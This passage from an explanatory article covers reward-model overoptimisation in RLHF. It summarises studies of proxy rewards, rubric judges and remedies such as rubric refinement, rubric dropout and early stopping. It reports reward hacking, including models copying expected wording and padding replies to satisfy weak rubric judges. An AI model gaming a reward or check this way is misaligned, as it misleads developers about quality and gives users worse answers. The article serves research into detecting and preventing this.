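| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If a developer tested this reward on pairs of different replies from the original model, the more acceptable reply would score higher 92 per cent of the time, because nearly every pair consists of the good reply and the fair one. The table below shows what happens when the developer optimises harder by lowering λ, the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

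| Penalty weight λ | Share of rare replies | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training first replaces fair replies with good ones, so acceptability rises. It then replaces good replies with rare ones, and acceptability falls below its starting level while the reward continues to rise. At λ = 0.02, the reward would misorder nearly every pair of different replies from the trained model. This is the same reward function that scored 92 per cent, but training has changed the replies it is applied to. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point and proposes treating the reward as uncertain during optimisation.

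An error has this effect only if optimisation favours the replies that the reward overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward which is too high by the same amount for every reply still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring reply does no harm. In one case it cites, an edited prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model had copied their wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

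A wrong assumption about how raters judge can also cause such errors, and collecting more answers won't remove them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash, and in the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Under the usual model, raters add up the reward within each clip, so they should prefer the car that hasn't hit anything yet. Knox and colleagues instead assume that raters judge how far the car's actions fall short of the best available ones. In a grid-world task, their model predicted people's choices better and led to policies that better matched those preferences.

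### The early measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score rises and falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

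They used two methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, halfway to the point where it has all disappeared. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), about 37 per cent of the way to the corresponding point. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

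Larger proxy models and more training data produced higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the penalty may depend heavily on their training settings.

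Random error in the proxy would not normally make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same spread, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each extra proxy point. The measured decline therefore needs another explanation, such as systematic errors that favour unusual replies.

Disagreement between raters can't explain the decline either, because the reply with the higher gold-model score was always labelled as the better one. A reward model trained on the preferences of a divided public would have this problem in addition to the losses from pooling those preferences.

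*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. Correcting for reply length did not remove it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Without one, a survey designer can't calculate how many more answers would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

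### Training against a rubric

Recent work finds the same rise and fall when a language model scores replies against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three more capable models recheck the results. They counted the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied but all three checkers rejected.

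With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting a reply that met only one part of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

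On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. A better judge helps a great deal, but it can apply only the criteria it is given. Even with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded replies for including things, which encouraged longer replies with more claims. As with the missing vase, nobody had written a criterion for what the training damaged.

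### Which remedies help

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a proxy reward's accuracy matters most among the best replies. If the original model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, the trained model gives replies from the top tenth 63 per cent of the time. A proxy that ranks the top replies correctly can therefore misjudge most of the others and still work well.

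Their starting rubrics did the opposite, matching the reference judge on 66.2 per cent of pairs of weaker replies but only 40.3 per cent of pairs of stronger ones, with ties counted as errors. To improve them, the researchers had a language model compare the two highest-scoring replies, add the difference to the rubric as a new criterion, and repeat. Four rounds raised accuracy on the stronger pairs to 49.2 per cent. With a more diverse set of replies, accuracy was slightly lower at 47.9 per cent, but the trained model's win rate on health questions rose from 21.7 to 34.4 per cent.

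The refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. The same language model proposed the criteria and judged the winner, so the gains may be smaller with a different judge. The lesson for a public survey is to have people compare excellent replies as well as ordinary ones, because training will soon produce mostly high-scoring replies.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 to 50 per cent of its criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. This works less well when several criteria test for the same thing. If a criterion appears in four wordings, dropping half of the rubric at random removes all four only about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which worked better.

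The table shows their results for an eight-billion-parameter model, with scores from a stronger judge that played no part in training.

| Training | Medical: peak | Medical: average late in training | Science: peak | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduces the decline, but stopping near the peak would help more. On the science questions, the model trained on the full rubric scored about 10 points higher at its peak than the dropout model did late in training. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Yang and colleagues also used a judge that cost 20 times as much, but it was too expensive for anything more than periodic checks.

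Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning that requires fewer resources. They have the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those replies drops when the rubric is hidden. The drop shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In their runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked. This plateau can show when to stop using a weak judge, but the method can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

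*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can watch a model learn to exploit them and test whether an automated detector can identify the exploitation.

Developers can also collect fresh human feedback and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

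Most of these experiments used another language model as the final judge, so they don't show when members of the public would start to dislike the results. A developer who trains on surveyed preferences could reserve part of the survey budget to ask new people, at intervals during training, to compare whole replies from the current model with earlier ones. If they stop preferring the newer replies, training has probably gone far enough. They should see the replies without the rubric, so that they can object to faults it leaves out.
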